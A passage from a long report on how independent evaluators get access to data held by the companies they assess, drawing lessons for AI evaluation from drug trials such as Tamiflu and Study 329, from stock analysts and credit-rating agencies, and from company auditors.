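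It is much less clear whether researchers could study ordinary conversations. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. They see two possible grounds for access. OpenAI has to assess risks from systems "related" to the search engine, and the chat function may count as one. If it doesn't, researchers could still study how OpenAI designs and trains the model, because that affects the search results too.

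The first argument seems reasonable to me only to the extent that the two functions are hard to separate. In ChatGPT they often are, since the same model decides whether to search and then writes the answer. Even if a regulator accepts the argument, researchers would probably have to work in a secure environment, because conversations with a chatbot are at least as private as anything on social media. They might perhaps use a system like Clio that shows them only groups of conversations. Unlike in Anthropic's pilot, a regulator would choose the researchers and settle the terms.

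The route to public data will add little, because most activity on ChatGPT is visible only to the user. The rules also don't cover Claude, which is not a designated service, so outside researchers still need Anthropic to give them access to its logs.

OpenAI's EU base is in Ireland, so applications about ChatGPT go into the same queue as those about TikTok and Meta. If a researcher applies in the first week of January 2027 and the Irish coordinator takes the full 80 working days, the decision will come in late April or early May, and OpenAI will then have 15 days to ask for changes.

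## Clinical trial data held by drug companies

Drug companies usually run the trials used to decide whether they can sell their products, so, as in AI, the company being evaluated holds the evidence. Outside researchers have obtained the full records of some trials and compared them with the published journal articles. This let them see what readers had not been shown while only the companies had the full records, a comparison nobody can yet make for AI evaluations.

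### Who sees what in a drug trial

A randomised trial assigns patients at random to get either the drug or a placebo or another treatment. The sponsor is the company or institution responsible for the trial, and the investigators are the doctors who treat and assess the patients.

| Party | What it usually sees |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | Everything |
| Investigators | The records of their own patients, but not always the combined data |
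| Regulator | The company's reports on its trials, sometimes in full and sometimes in part |
| Journal readers | An article of a few pages |

A clinical study report is the detailed account of a single trial that a company submits to regulators. It can run to thousands of pages and includes the protocol (the plan for the trial), the statistical plan and blank case report forms, which doctors use to note each patient's symptoms and side effects during the trial. Patient-level data record what happened to each participant, and the rawest version is the completed case report forms.

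### How reviewers got the Tamiflu reports

The Swiss company Roche sells the flu drug oseltamivir as Tamiflu. In 2003, Kaiser and colleagues pooled ten trials and reported that the drug cut hospital admissions from 1.7% of patients to 0.7%, and chest infections needing antibiotics from 10.3% to 4.6%. Roche had sponsored all ten trials, funded the pooled analysis and employed some of its authors. Governments soon began to stockpile Tamiflu and spent billions of pounds on it and a rival drug. In their pandemic plans, Britain and the United States both assumed that treatment would cut hospital admissions by about half.

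Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, accepted the claim about complications in 2006, largely because of the 2003 paper. Three years later, during the swine flu pandemic, a reader pointed out that only two of the ten trials had ever been published. According to Jefferson (2014), in *Multisystem failure*, the Cochrane team asked for the rest, but the 2003 paper's authors replied that they did not have the data and referred the team to Roche. Roche wanted a confidentiality agreement with a secrecy clause, which the team refused to sign. In December 2009 the team announced that it was no longer sure whether the drug reduced complications.

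Roche then promised to release the full reports "within the coming days", but the 3,195 pages it sent that month contained no complete reports. In 2011 the team obtained over 20,000 pages from 16 reports through a freedom of information request to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). All but one of those reports were also incomplete, because the EMA had approved the drug without requiring the full dataset.

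The medical journal *BMJ* began publishing the team's correspondence with Roche and the public agencies in October 2012. The next year GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which makes the rival drug zanamivir, dropped its demand for a contract and sent 30 full reports. Roche followed with 77 and placed no limits on their use. Getting the reports had taken the team three and a half years. Jefferson was a party to this dispute and had been an expert witness in a lawsuit about oseltamivir, though he had also worked as a consultant for Roche.

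### What the full reports showed

Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) obtained 107 clinical study reports, totalling more than 160,000 pages, for *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*. They formally analysed 46 trials, 20 of them on oseltamivir. The table compares the 2003 claims with the review's findings on treating adults.

| Outcome | Pooled analysis, 2003 | Cochrane review, 2014 |
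|---|---|---|
| Time until symptoms first eased | – | 16.8 hours sooner (6.3 days instead of 7) |
| Hospital admissions | 59% lower | No significant difference |
| Chest complications | 55% fewer infections needing antibiotics | 1 fewer case of pneumonia per 100 people treated, but nobody had verified the diagnoses |
| Nausea | Harms not reported | 1 extra case per 28 people treated |
| Vomiting | Harms not reported | 1 extra case per 22 people treated |

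Few people in the trials went to hospital, so the 95% confidence interval for the effect on hospital admissions is wide, from a 43% reduction to a 50% increase. That range is hard to reconcile with the 59% reduction claimed in 2003, but it is consistent with a smaller benefit.

Oseltamivir did help to prevent flu. Among people who took it as a precaution, about 3 fewer in every 100 developed symptoms, but about 1 extra person in 94 had a psychiatric side effect.

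The full reports showed that the trials could not establish whether the drug reduced the risk of pneumonia. None defined pneumonia, and most relied on what patients said. In the five trials with a more detailed diagnostic form, the drug had no significant effect. Roche said at a meeting in 2013 that it had not asked doctors to look for complications and "weren't that stringent at the time". The 2003 paper mentioned no such doubt, so readers without the full reports could not have known how weak the underlying records were.

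Both sides accept that oseltamivir shortens symptoms in otherwise healthy adults by up to a day, but they disagree about how. According to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, the Cochrane team thinks the drug eases symptoms in some general way, while Roche-sponsored researchers say it acts specifically against the virus. The article also cites observational studies in which severely ill patients who received the drug were less likely to die, and recommends keeping stockpiles for such patients. Jefferson objects that many of these studies lack data and ignore survivor bias. Patients who die quickly have less chance to be given the drug, so the treated group looks healthier than it should.

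Both positions in this disagreement are reasonable, since no trial had enough patients, or patients who were sick enough, to measure deaths. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) responded to the 2014 review by saying it still recommended both drugs, according to a timeline from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM).

### Study 329

The Tamiflu reports mostly cast doubt on claims that had been made confidently. For paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil, researchers with access to the records reached the opposite of the original conclusion.

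Study 329 was a trial of 275 adolescents with major depression, which GSK's predecessor SmithKline Beecham ran at 12 North American centres from 1994. The participants took paroxetine, a placebo or an older drug called imipramine. In 2001, an article in a leading child psychiatry journal reported that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol and found that paroxetine was neither safe nor effective for adolescents.

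After eight weeks, scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo. The 1.6-point difference was not statistically significant, and the protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Paroxetine did not beat placebo on any outcome named in the protocol. The article's positive results came from four outcomes that the company added later. The company reported choosing them about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug, but GSK never produced the plan that would prove this, despite the team's repeated requests.

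The article also understated the harms. The table shows how many patients in each group had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or injured themselves.

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The company had mostly recorded these events as "emotional lability", a term that would alarm few readers. Part of the increase in the last row comes from counting the weeks when patients were coming off the drug. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that a few cases were judgement calls and that other researchers might reach different totals.

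The team's efficacy figures matched those in the company's clinical study report, which was already on GSK's website. Anyone who compared that report with the protocol could have seen that the drug had failed on its planned outcomes. But to assess the harms, the team also needed the report's appendices, which it used to recount the suicidal events, and the case report forms, where it found 23 side effects of paroxetine that the company had never copied into its tables.

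GSK approved the team's analysis plan before giving it access to those forms, about 77,000 pages in all, through a remote desktop so awkward that only one person could effectively do the reading. The team checked 93 of the 275 forms, choosing patients who had dropped out or were known to have become suicidal, and found at least 1,000 pages missing. These patients were the most likely to have had side effects, so the unchecked forms can't be assumed to contain side effects at the same rate.

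Two members of the team had worked for GSK's opponents in lawsuits, one as an expert witness and the other as a paid analyst for a law firm. Readers could reasonably worry about this, but the team classified the side effects without knowing who had taken which drug, and it published its data tables and code so others could check the work. GSK has maintained that the 2001 article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views" of its authors.

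Correcting the literature has been much slower than reanalysing the trial. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents. The journal first attached a warning to the article on 30 September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued its owner and publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026. In April 2026 the journal was still reviewing the article and had not retracted it, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

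### Whether sponsorship changes results

Critics picked Tamiflu and Study 329 for scrutiny because something already looked wrong, so neither case shows how common the problem is. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

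Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if 60 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of 100 sponsored studies would. The evidence on harms was too limited to say much.

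Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results. The comparison alone does not prove this, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. Companies may be better at picking drugs that work, or more inclined to pay for a trial once earlier evidence looks promising, and neither would count as bias. They may also bias the results by comparing their drug with a weak alternative or leaving disappointing trials unpublished.

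Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks of their methods, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Sloppy methods therefore do not seem to explain the difference, and an evaluator who inspected only the methods would miss the cause.

In sponsored studies, the conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often (a ratio of 0.83). This is more suggestive about cause, because picking better drugs would make the results more favourable but would not make authors describe a given result too generously. However, the finding rests on only six papers and does not show who chose the wording.

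The pattern may have continued. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. Data were directly available to others for 5 of the 409 trials, and for the rest there was either no access or some other route to it.

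### Who had the right to stop publication

Sponsors could influence what doctors read by controlling publication. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined how often sponsors reserved that power in 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved the protocols between 2000 and 2003.

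Of these protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of them, or 86%, the company could block a manuscript or at least review it first. Only 39 left the investigators free. (The other 24 referred to separate documents that the team could not see.)

The team found journal articles for 268 of the trials whose agreements it could read, and 197 of those articles did not mention the agreement. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials restricted publication. By contrast, METR told readers of its 2026 assessment that Anthropic could redact it.

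The study shows how common these powers were, not how often companies used them. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask investigators whether a sponsor had ever changed or stopped a paper. Because the wording was often ambiguous, they also had to combine the right to block a paper with the right to review it, which is much less worrying. Publication rates give a rough check on whether companies used these powers. Investigators published 61% of the trials with restrictions and 72% of those without. But the second group had only 39 trials, so chance could easily produce that gap, and most of those trials had academic sponsors, so they differed in other ways too.

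The sample is also old, and practices may have improved since, but the method is still useful. Kasenda and colleagues were able to get the protocols without going through the sponsors because ethics committees also held copies. They deliberately did not ask sponsors for permission, because those with poor reporting practices might have refused.

### Registration and the European publication policy

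Trial registration gives everyone a small part of that independent record. The sponsor describes the trial and its planned outcomes in a public database before recruiting patients. Leading medical journals have required this since 2005. If all the Tamiflu trials had been registered, any reader could have noticed that eight of the ten in the 2003 paper were unpublished. Registration would also have exposed the four added outcomes in Study 329. But it would not have revealed the suicidal events, because a register contains plans and summary results, not individual patients' records.

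The EMA goes further by publishing the clinical study reports themselves. According to *Legacy procedures* (Fernández López, 2024), it began publishing them in October 2016 and suspended publication in December 2018, when Brexit disrupted its work. The EMA made an exception for COVID-19 medicines in 2020 and resumed publication for medicines with new active substances in September 2023.

According to Kirkegaard (2025), a consultant who advises companies on these rules, the scope widened in April 2025 to include major new uses of existing medicines, as well as applications that the EMA rejected or the company withdrew. Including failures is an improvement because a company has little reason to publicise a drug that regulators turned down. The plan presented in *Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024) excluded generics and biosimilars, which are copies or near-copies of existing medicines.

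Anyone can register on EMA's *Clinical data publication* site and read the reports, so outsiders no longer need to spend years asking for them. Companies can still withhold some information from publication, within limits the EMA sets. The policy covers reports but not yet patient-level data. Access to the reports would have been enough to expose the weak definitions in the Tamiflu trials, but not the side effects missing from the tables in Study 329.

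### Yale's data access project and the two Medtronic reviews

Patient-level data are harder to publish because someone might identify the patients. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) project offers a compromise in which companies make their trial data available, researchers apply to use them, and Yale decides who gets access. Johnson & Johnson has let the project decide requests for its drug trial data since 2014. The company helps pay for the project, but applicants do not have to stay on good terms with the company to get the data.

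The project's first test was Infuse, a product from the device company Medtronic that makes bone grow after spinal surgery. By 2011 critics were reporting far more complications than the early articles had. *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2* reports that US Senate Finance Committee staff found Medtronic had been heavily involved in drafting and editing journal articles by doctors who were its paid consultants.

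Medtronic gave Yale its patient-level data on Infuse and paid for a review. Yale commissioned two reviews, from teams at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University, which worked separately on the same data. Both compared Infuse with the usual treatment, a graft of the patient's own bone, and found little difference in how well patients were doing after two years.

The two teams reached somewhat different conclusions. The York team concluded that Infuse made the bones more likely to fuse but reduced pain too little for patients to notice. The Oregon team found no proven clinical advantage. Both saw more cancers among patients who had received Infuse. York called this evidence inconclusive, while Oregon reported an increased risk but warned that the cases were few and of many different kinds.

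With only one review, readers could not have told which findings depended on the team's choices. Both reviews found no large benefit, but the finding on cancer risk depended more on how each team handled a few cases. Since both teams had the same data, unequal access could not explain the difference. Adding a second team roughly doubles the cost and cannot catch errors in the data that both receive. The added cost is still small compared with the consequences of a mistaken decision about a product that surgeons use on many thousands of people.

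### The regulator's access

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw the full Tamiflu reports long before the Cochrane team did. Its access was as exclusive as any invited evaluator's, but it did not depend on Roche's goodwill. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to satisfy the FDA and cannot apply to a more lenient agency instead. Industry fees fund much of the FDA's work on drugs, but a company cannot withhold them because it dislikes a decision.

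The FDA used this position well. It re-ran Roche's analyses, and one of its reviewers called Tamiflu's benefits "modest" six times in four pages. In 2000 it told Roche that advertising a 45% reduction in secondary infections was "false or misleading". The American label stated that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial infections. The pooled analysis still included a similar claim in 2003, and the CDC, also a federal agency, accepted it.

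The EMA had only partial reports and reached the opposite conclusion from the FDA. Two of the outside experts it consulted had appeared in Roche's promotional material, and Jefferson could not find out whether they had told the agency. The EMA's power to refuse approval was of limited use here because its rules did not require the complete evidence.

A regulator can see all the trial data and judge it well without correcting what doctors read. In November 2026 the psychiatrist Kennedy wrote in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that the FDA had judged a trial of the antidepressant Auvelity to be negative, but that the *American Journal of Psychiatry* had published it as clearly positive. Kennedy was able to challenge the article in a letter to the journal because the FDA's documents were available to outsiders. It took over 200 hours to read the FDA documents, the trial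 documents and legal filings.

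## Stock analysts and rating agencies with private access to companies

Stock analysts and credit-rating agencies get much of their information from the companies they judge. If this dependence makes them more lenient, their judgements should shift when its terms change. Researchers have studied two such changes. In 1974 the rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) began to charge the companies it rated instead of the investors who used the ratings, and in 2000 a new US rule stopped companies from giving important news only to chosen analysts. Another rule, in force since 2010, lets rating agencies see the data their rivals receive, but it seems to have produced no competing ratings.

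### Private briefings for analysts

The analysts in these studies publish forecasts of a company's earnings and recommend whether to buy or sell its shares. Before the rule changed, a finance director could tell a few of them that the quarter was going badly, and they could warn their clients before the public knew. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, calls this selective disclosure.

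The SEC's *Commission Votes to End Selective Disclosure* (2000) announced Regulation Fair Disclosure, which took effect that October. A company that intentionally discloses material information (roughly, anything that would matter to an investor) must now do so publicly. According to *SEC Regulation FD*, the SEC received more than 6,000 comment letters about the rule, mostly from individual investors worried about fairness.

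Selective disclosure also gave companies ways to punish critics. Dawn Matsumoto, an accounting researcher, lists several in the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006). A company could bar an analyst from meetings, ignore the analyst's phone calls or refuse to take their questions on a conference call. The analyst's forecasts would then get worse, and clients might leave.

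### How to detect a conversation nobody recorded

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, could not observe private conversations between companies and analysts, so they looked for effects on the analysts' forecasts. Private information should make forecasts more accurate. If companies reward praise with information, the forecasts of analysts who have just praised a company should improve more than those of analysts who have just criticised it.

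They measured accuracy relative to other analysts, because forecasts can become more or less accurate for everyone at once. In an invented example, two analysts and their competitors are all wrong by 10 cents a share on average. One analyst then upgrades the company and the other downgrades it. In the next period the competitors are wrong by 8 cents, the upgrader by 5 and the downgrader by 7. Everyone has improved, but the upgrader has gained 3 cents on the competitors and the downgrader only 1. Favouritism towards the upgrader would produce a difference like this one of 2 cents.

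Chen and Matsumoto studied roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002 and found that analysts who made more favourable recommendations improved more in relative accuracy afterwards. A second test, of how often analysts issued forecasts alone or alongside others, gave a consistent result.

The pattern appeared before the rule but not after it, which makes favouritism a more convincing explanation. An innocent cause would probably have continued after October 2000. For example, if companies that are doing well are easier to forecast, a disclosure rule would not change that.

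It is less clear that the rule ended the favouritism. The data cover seven years before the rule but only about twenty months after it, during the dot-com crash, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect. The University of Washington's release says only that the rule "may be marginally effective".

The study measured how companies treated analysts, not whether analysts softened their opinions. Matsumoto argues that they probably did, because an analyst who expects to lose information after a negative report has less reason to write one. This is plausible but hard to test on later recommendations. As Chen and Palmon explain, a 2003 legal settlement also strengthened analysts' independence, so any change after that date could have either cause.

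### What the rule cost and what it left alone

Scott Findlay and Prem Mathew compared the forecasts of 3,000 analysts before and after the rule. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, forecasts became less accurate on average. Analysts who had been the most accurate did relatively worse, and those who had been the least accurate did relatively better. Some of this change would have happened anyway, because the best forecasters in any period are partly lucky, but we would also expect it if the best analysts had relied on private briefings.

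The fall in average accuracy is the more important drawback. Companies may have responded to the rule by telling everyone less, although the 2001 recession probably also made earnings harder to predict. If the rule was responsible, analysts became more independent partly because they had less information.

Analysts also kept some private access, because the rule restricts what managers can reveal to them but does not ban private meetings. Brokers hold conferences where their clients can meet a company's managers. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (Green, Jame and colleagues, 2014) found that hosting a company helped the broker's own analysts. When they changed a recommendation, the share price moved more than when analysts at other brokers changed theirs. This difference was larger in the days after the conference and for brokers that hosted the company more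 often. The host's analysts also made more accurate and timely earnings forecasts.

The timing suggests that the analysts learned something useful at the conference. It does not show that they became more lenient toward the companies that attended, and investors who suspected this would probably have paid less attention to the recommendations. But a broker that benefits this much from a company's attendance has an obvious reason not to offend the company.

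Companies can also favour friendly analysts in public. *Playing Favorites* examines earnings calls, where managers answer analysts' questions. Companies that disproportionately called on optimistic analysts tended to perform worse afterwards, which suggests that some were avoiding questions about bad news. Everyone on the call heard the same answers, so this was consistent with equal disclosure, but the companies still influenced what was disclosed by choosing who could ask. OpenAI can similarly influence what Apollo learns by deciding which employees it may talk to.

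### S&P's change of customer in 1974

When a company borrows money by issuing bonds, a credit-rating agency gives an opinion on how likely the company is to repay. A higher rating usually means a lower interest rate. Agencies used to earn their money by selling ratings to investors, but the two largest began charging bond issuers instead, Moody's in 1970 and S&P in July 1974.

So for about four years, issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings the two agencies gave the same bonds between 1971 and 1978.

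| Period | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | S&P's ratings compared with Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 to mid-1974 | Issuers | Investors | Lower |
| Mid-1974 to 1978 | Issuers | Issuers | No different |

S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the higher ratings lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. A stronger economy probably doesn't explain the rise, because it should also have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds.

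The increase also appeared only in bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer. These were bonds likely to bring higher fees, and bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

But higher ratings are not necessarily inflated. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974 because it knew less. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that an agency under contract with an issuer should get more private information. After the change, agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, and predicted them earlier, relative to agencies paid by investors. Companies they rated more optimistically tended to be more profitable later.

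This is strong evidence that ratings did not get worse overall. Private information could also explain part of the result from Jiang and colleagues, because it probably helps most with weaker borrowers, whose prospects are harder to judge. It is a weaker explanation for why ratings rose where fees were higher, although the issuers who paid the most may also have shared the most information.

Both explanations could be right. Private information may have improved most ratings while the fees raised some doubtful ones, and a study of average accuracy could easily miss the second effect. Companies that paid for ratings also shared information with the agency, so the 1974 change cannot cleanly separate the effects of the two. METR's refusal of payment helps separate them, since any leniency would have to come from its access or its social ties.

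### Investors want particular ratings too

Going back to charging investors would not remove the problem. An investor who already owns a bond benefits if its rating goes up. Rules also require some investors to hold more capital in reserve against low-rated bonds, so they may want a risky, high-paying bond to carry a good rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest.

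CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that participants who rated companies leaned towards their client's position, but the bias was smaller when the company's investors were more sophisticated. People apparently take more care when their readers are likely to notice a mistake.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop around for the highest rating and that agencies inflate ratings to win their business. But he argues, based on a historical test, that removing this incentive would not be enough to make ratings accurate, because agencies also need a reason to do the work well.

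### Rule 17g-5 and the unused data

The financial crisis of 2008 made rating agencies notorious. They had given far too favourable ratings to many structured finance products, which are securities that pay investors from a pool of loans such as mortgages. The SEC let the agencies go on charging the banks and companies that put these deals together, known as arrangers, but it amended Rule 17g-5 so that other agencies could check the ratings. Of the five questions in the first section, it was trying to improve the answer to the last. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) sets out how the system works:

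1. An arranger hires an agency and promises in writing to post everything it gives that agency on a password-protected website, at the same time.
2. The hired agency keeps a list of the deals it is rating and where to find the data on each one.
3. A rival agency that files a certificate with the SEC gets free access to the hired agency's list and the arranger's data.
4. The rival can then publish its own rating, which nobody has commissioned.

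The SEC hoped that these unsolicited ratings would expose inflated ones. The threat of exposure would also give a hired agency a reason to resist pressure from an arranger.

The rule led to no unsolicited ratings in its first decade, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *SEC Fix for Conflicts of Interest at Credit-Ratings Firms Has Failed*. The SEC made a "thorough search" of its records and found no examples, and Moody's, S&P, Fitch and Kroll all said they had produced none.

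In November 2025, three trade groups asked the SEC to abolish the duty to post the data. CREFC, MBA and SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act* (2025) states that the groups knew of no unsolicited ratings in fifteen years and no investor who had asked for one. The groups have an interest in ending the rule because they represent businesses that have to post the data, but on this point their account agrees with the SEC's search.

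### Why rivals did not look

The simplest reason is that the work is expensive and nobody pays for it. Intralinks' *Will 10 Years of Scrutiny and COVID-19 Market Fallout Affect Rule 17g-5?* (2020) notes that rating a commercial property deal can require visiting buildings that account for up to 65% of the money lent. The paper also quotes the head of structured finance ratings at one of the three largest agencies as saying, "We have other work to do." Intralinks sells software for complying with the rule, so it has no obvious interest in making the rule look useless.

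The rule also gave the data to agencies with little reason to use it. According to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, only six agencies were registered to rate such products in 2024, and about two of them rated each deal. That left roughly four that could check the ratings, all of which might want the same arranger's business the next year. An agency that issued a harsh unsolicited rating would have to spend money producing it and could lose the arranger as a customer.

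A smaller agency with less business to lose would have had trouble getting investors to use its rating. The three largest agencies accounted for about 95% of outstanding ratings at the end of 2018, and the SEC notes that many investment funds' guidelines name the agencies whose ratings they accept.

Two conditions make casual checking even harder. A rival agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year must rate at least a tenth of them, so looking at 100 deals commits it to at least ten full ratings. It must also certify that it will use the data only to determine or monitor ratings. Agencies do publish commentaries criticising each other's ratings, which cost much less to produce, but the certificate appears to rule out using the data for them. Kane (2020), then head of the SEC office that oversees the agencies, asked in *The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation* whether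 the SEC should allow agencies to use the data for commentaries.

Academics might have been more willing to look at the data, since they can build careers on finding other people's mistakes. In February 2009, the SEC described an earlier plan that would have opened the data to them as well, but the final rule admitted only registered rating agencies.

### The price of posting everything

The rule did have one benefit. In 2013 Kevin Duignan of Fitch told Inside Mortgage Finance that agencies were "all getting the same information". An arranger therefore could not easily give one agency a more favorable account than another.

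However, the SEC estimates that compliance takes about 62,000 hours and costs $14.1 million a year, with nearly 90% of the hours spent updating data for older deals. The trade groups also complain that the rule discourages conversation, because arrangers have to post what they tell an agency, whether they say it or write it. Many therefore write cumbersome letters instead of calling. GlobalCapital's *SEC CMBS Rule Hits Credit-Raters Communication* reported a similar problem two years after the rule took effect. As with Regulation Fair Disclosure, requiring people to tell everyone seems to have led them to say less.

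### Paying someone to check

Opening the data removed one obstacle to checking ratings, but the work still cost money and could still offend a customer. Checking went better in the drug trial cases because somebody had a reason to read the data. Yale commissioned two teams to review Medtronic's data, and the Cochrane reviewers had already staked their reputation on Tamiflu's benefits when a reader challenged them.

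A regulator could create such a reason by paying for a few checks. Suppose it randomly picked 74 of the roughly 1,480 new deals each year, or one in twenty, and paid for a rating of each from an agency the arranger had not chosen. With the $14.1 million that compliance now costs, it could spend about $190,000 on each deal. Arrangers would not know in advance which deals it would pick, so even this small sample could discourage inflated ratings across the market.

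The US Congress considered going further by having an independent body assign a rating agency to each deal. Orrick, a law firm, reports that the SEC studied this idea in 2012, along with changes to Rule 17g-5 and to how agencies earn money. The SEC's staff recommended only a roundtable, which took place in May 2013.

An advisory subcommittee later discussed assigning agencies at random. The Structured Finance Association's *SFA Overview of FIMSAC Credit Ratings Subcommittee Meeting* reports that panellists saw random assignment as a potential solution but were unsure how the agencies would be paid. One participant also doubted that it would make agencies tougher on the largest issuers, because the person writing the rating might hope for a better-paid job at the bank.

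## Company auditors, bank examiners and an experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Nobody who discussed assigning rating agencies at random could say whether it would make them stricter. The Indian state of Gujarat tried assigning environmental auditors at random, along with three other changes, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

Company auditors and bank examiners also see records that outsiders cannot. A company chooses and pays its auditor, so American law relies on other rules to keep auditors honest. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, but examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York seem to have deferred to the banks.

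### What an auditor can see and say

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor checks them. British law lets the auditor see the company's books at any time and question its staff, who commit a crime if they knowingly mislead the auditor. American law also forbids managers to mislead auditors, but it protects access less directly. A company that sells shares to the public must file audited accounts, and an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must refuse to approve them. Withholding records therefore hurts the company, whereas Anthropic could decline METR's requests without a similar consequence.

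Auditors must also give their verdict in a standard form:

- An unqualified or "clean" opinion means that the accounts present the company's position fairly in all material respects, so that any errors are too small to matter to investors.
- A qualified opinion means the same, except for a problem that the auditor names.
- An adverse opinion means that the accounts are misleading.
- A disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to judge.

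Because the wording is fixed, a company has little room to negotiate a softer phrase, and investors notice any change. AI evaluators write their own conclusions, so a company can argue about tone, as OpenAI did over the Hugging Face report. The drawback of fixed wording is that a company whose accounts barely pass gets the same opinion as one whose accounts pass easily.

### Enron and the rules of 2002

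The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had given it clean opinions. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting.

Andersen could have lost about $1 million a week in fees by annoying Enron, though that does not prove the fees made it lenient. Critics concentrated on the consulting, but the $25 million in audit fees alone gave Andersen a reason to keep the client.

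Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which attacked the problem from several directions.

| Rule | What it left alone |
|---|---|
| Auditors may not keep an audited company's books, design its financial systems, value its assets or run its internal audit | Auditors can still sell tax advice if the company's audit committee approves |
| The lead partner must leave the audit after five years | The firm can stay for decades |
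| An audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | The money still comes from the company |
| A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit in the previous year | Auditors can take such jobs after a year |
| The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms and can punish them | Inspectors mostly see the auditor's files, not the company's |

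The fourth rule is stricter than AEF-1's checklist, under which an evaluator who left the company last month would pass. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, similar to the fifth rule.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the study of the Gujarat experiment, reports that three former heads of the SEC testified in favour of making companies change their audit firm regularly. Congress did not adopt the idea.

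### How often audits still fall short

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and publishes the results. Its most serious finding is that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The table shows the share of inspected audits with this deficiency, using figures from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

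| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The first four firms, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. Results elsewhere are worse. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that the board found problems in 39% of all the audits it inspected in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives a figure of 66% for audits of brokerage firms inspected in 2025.

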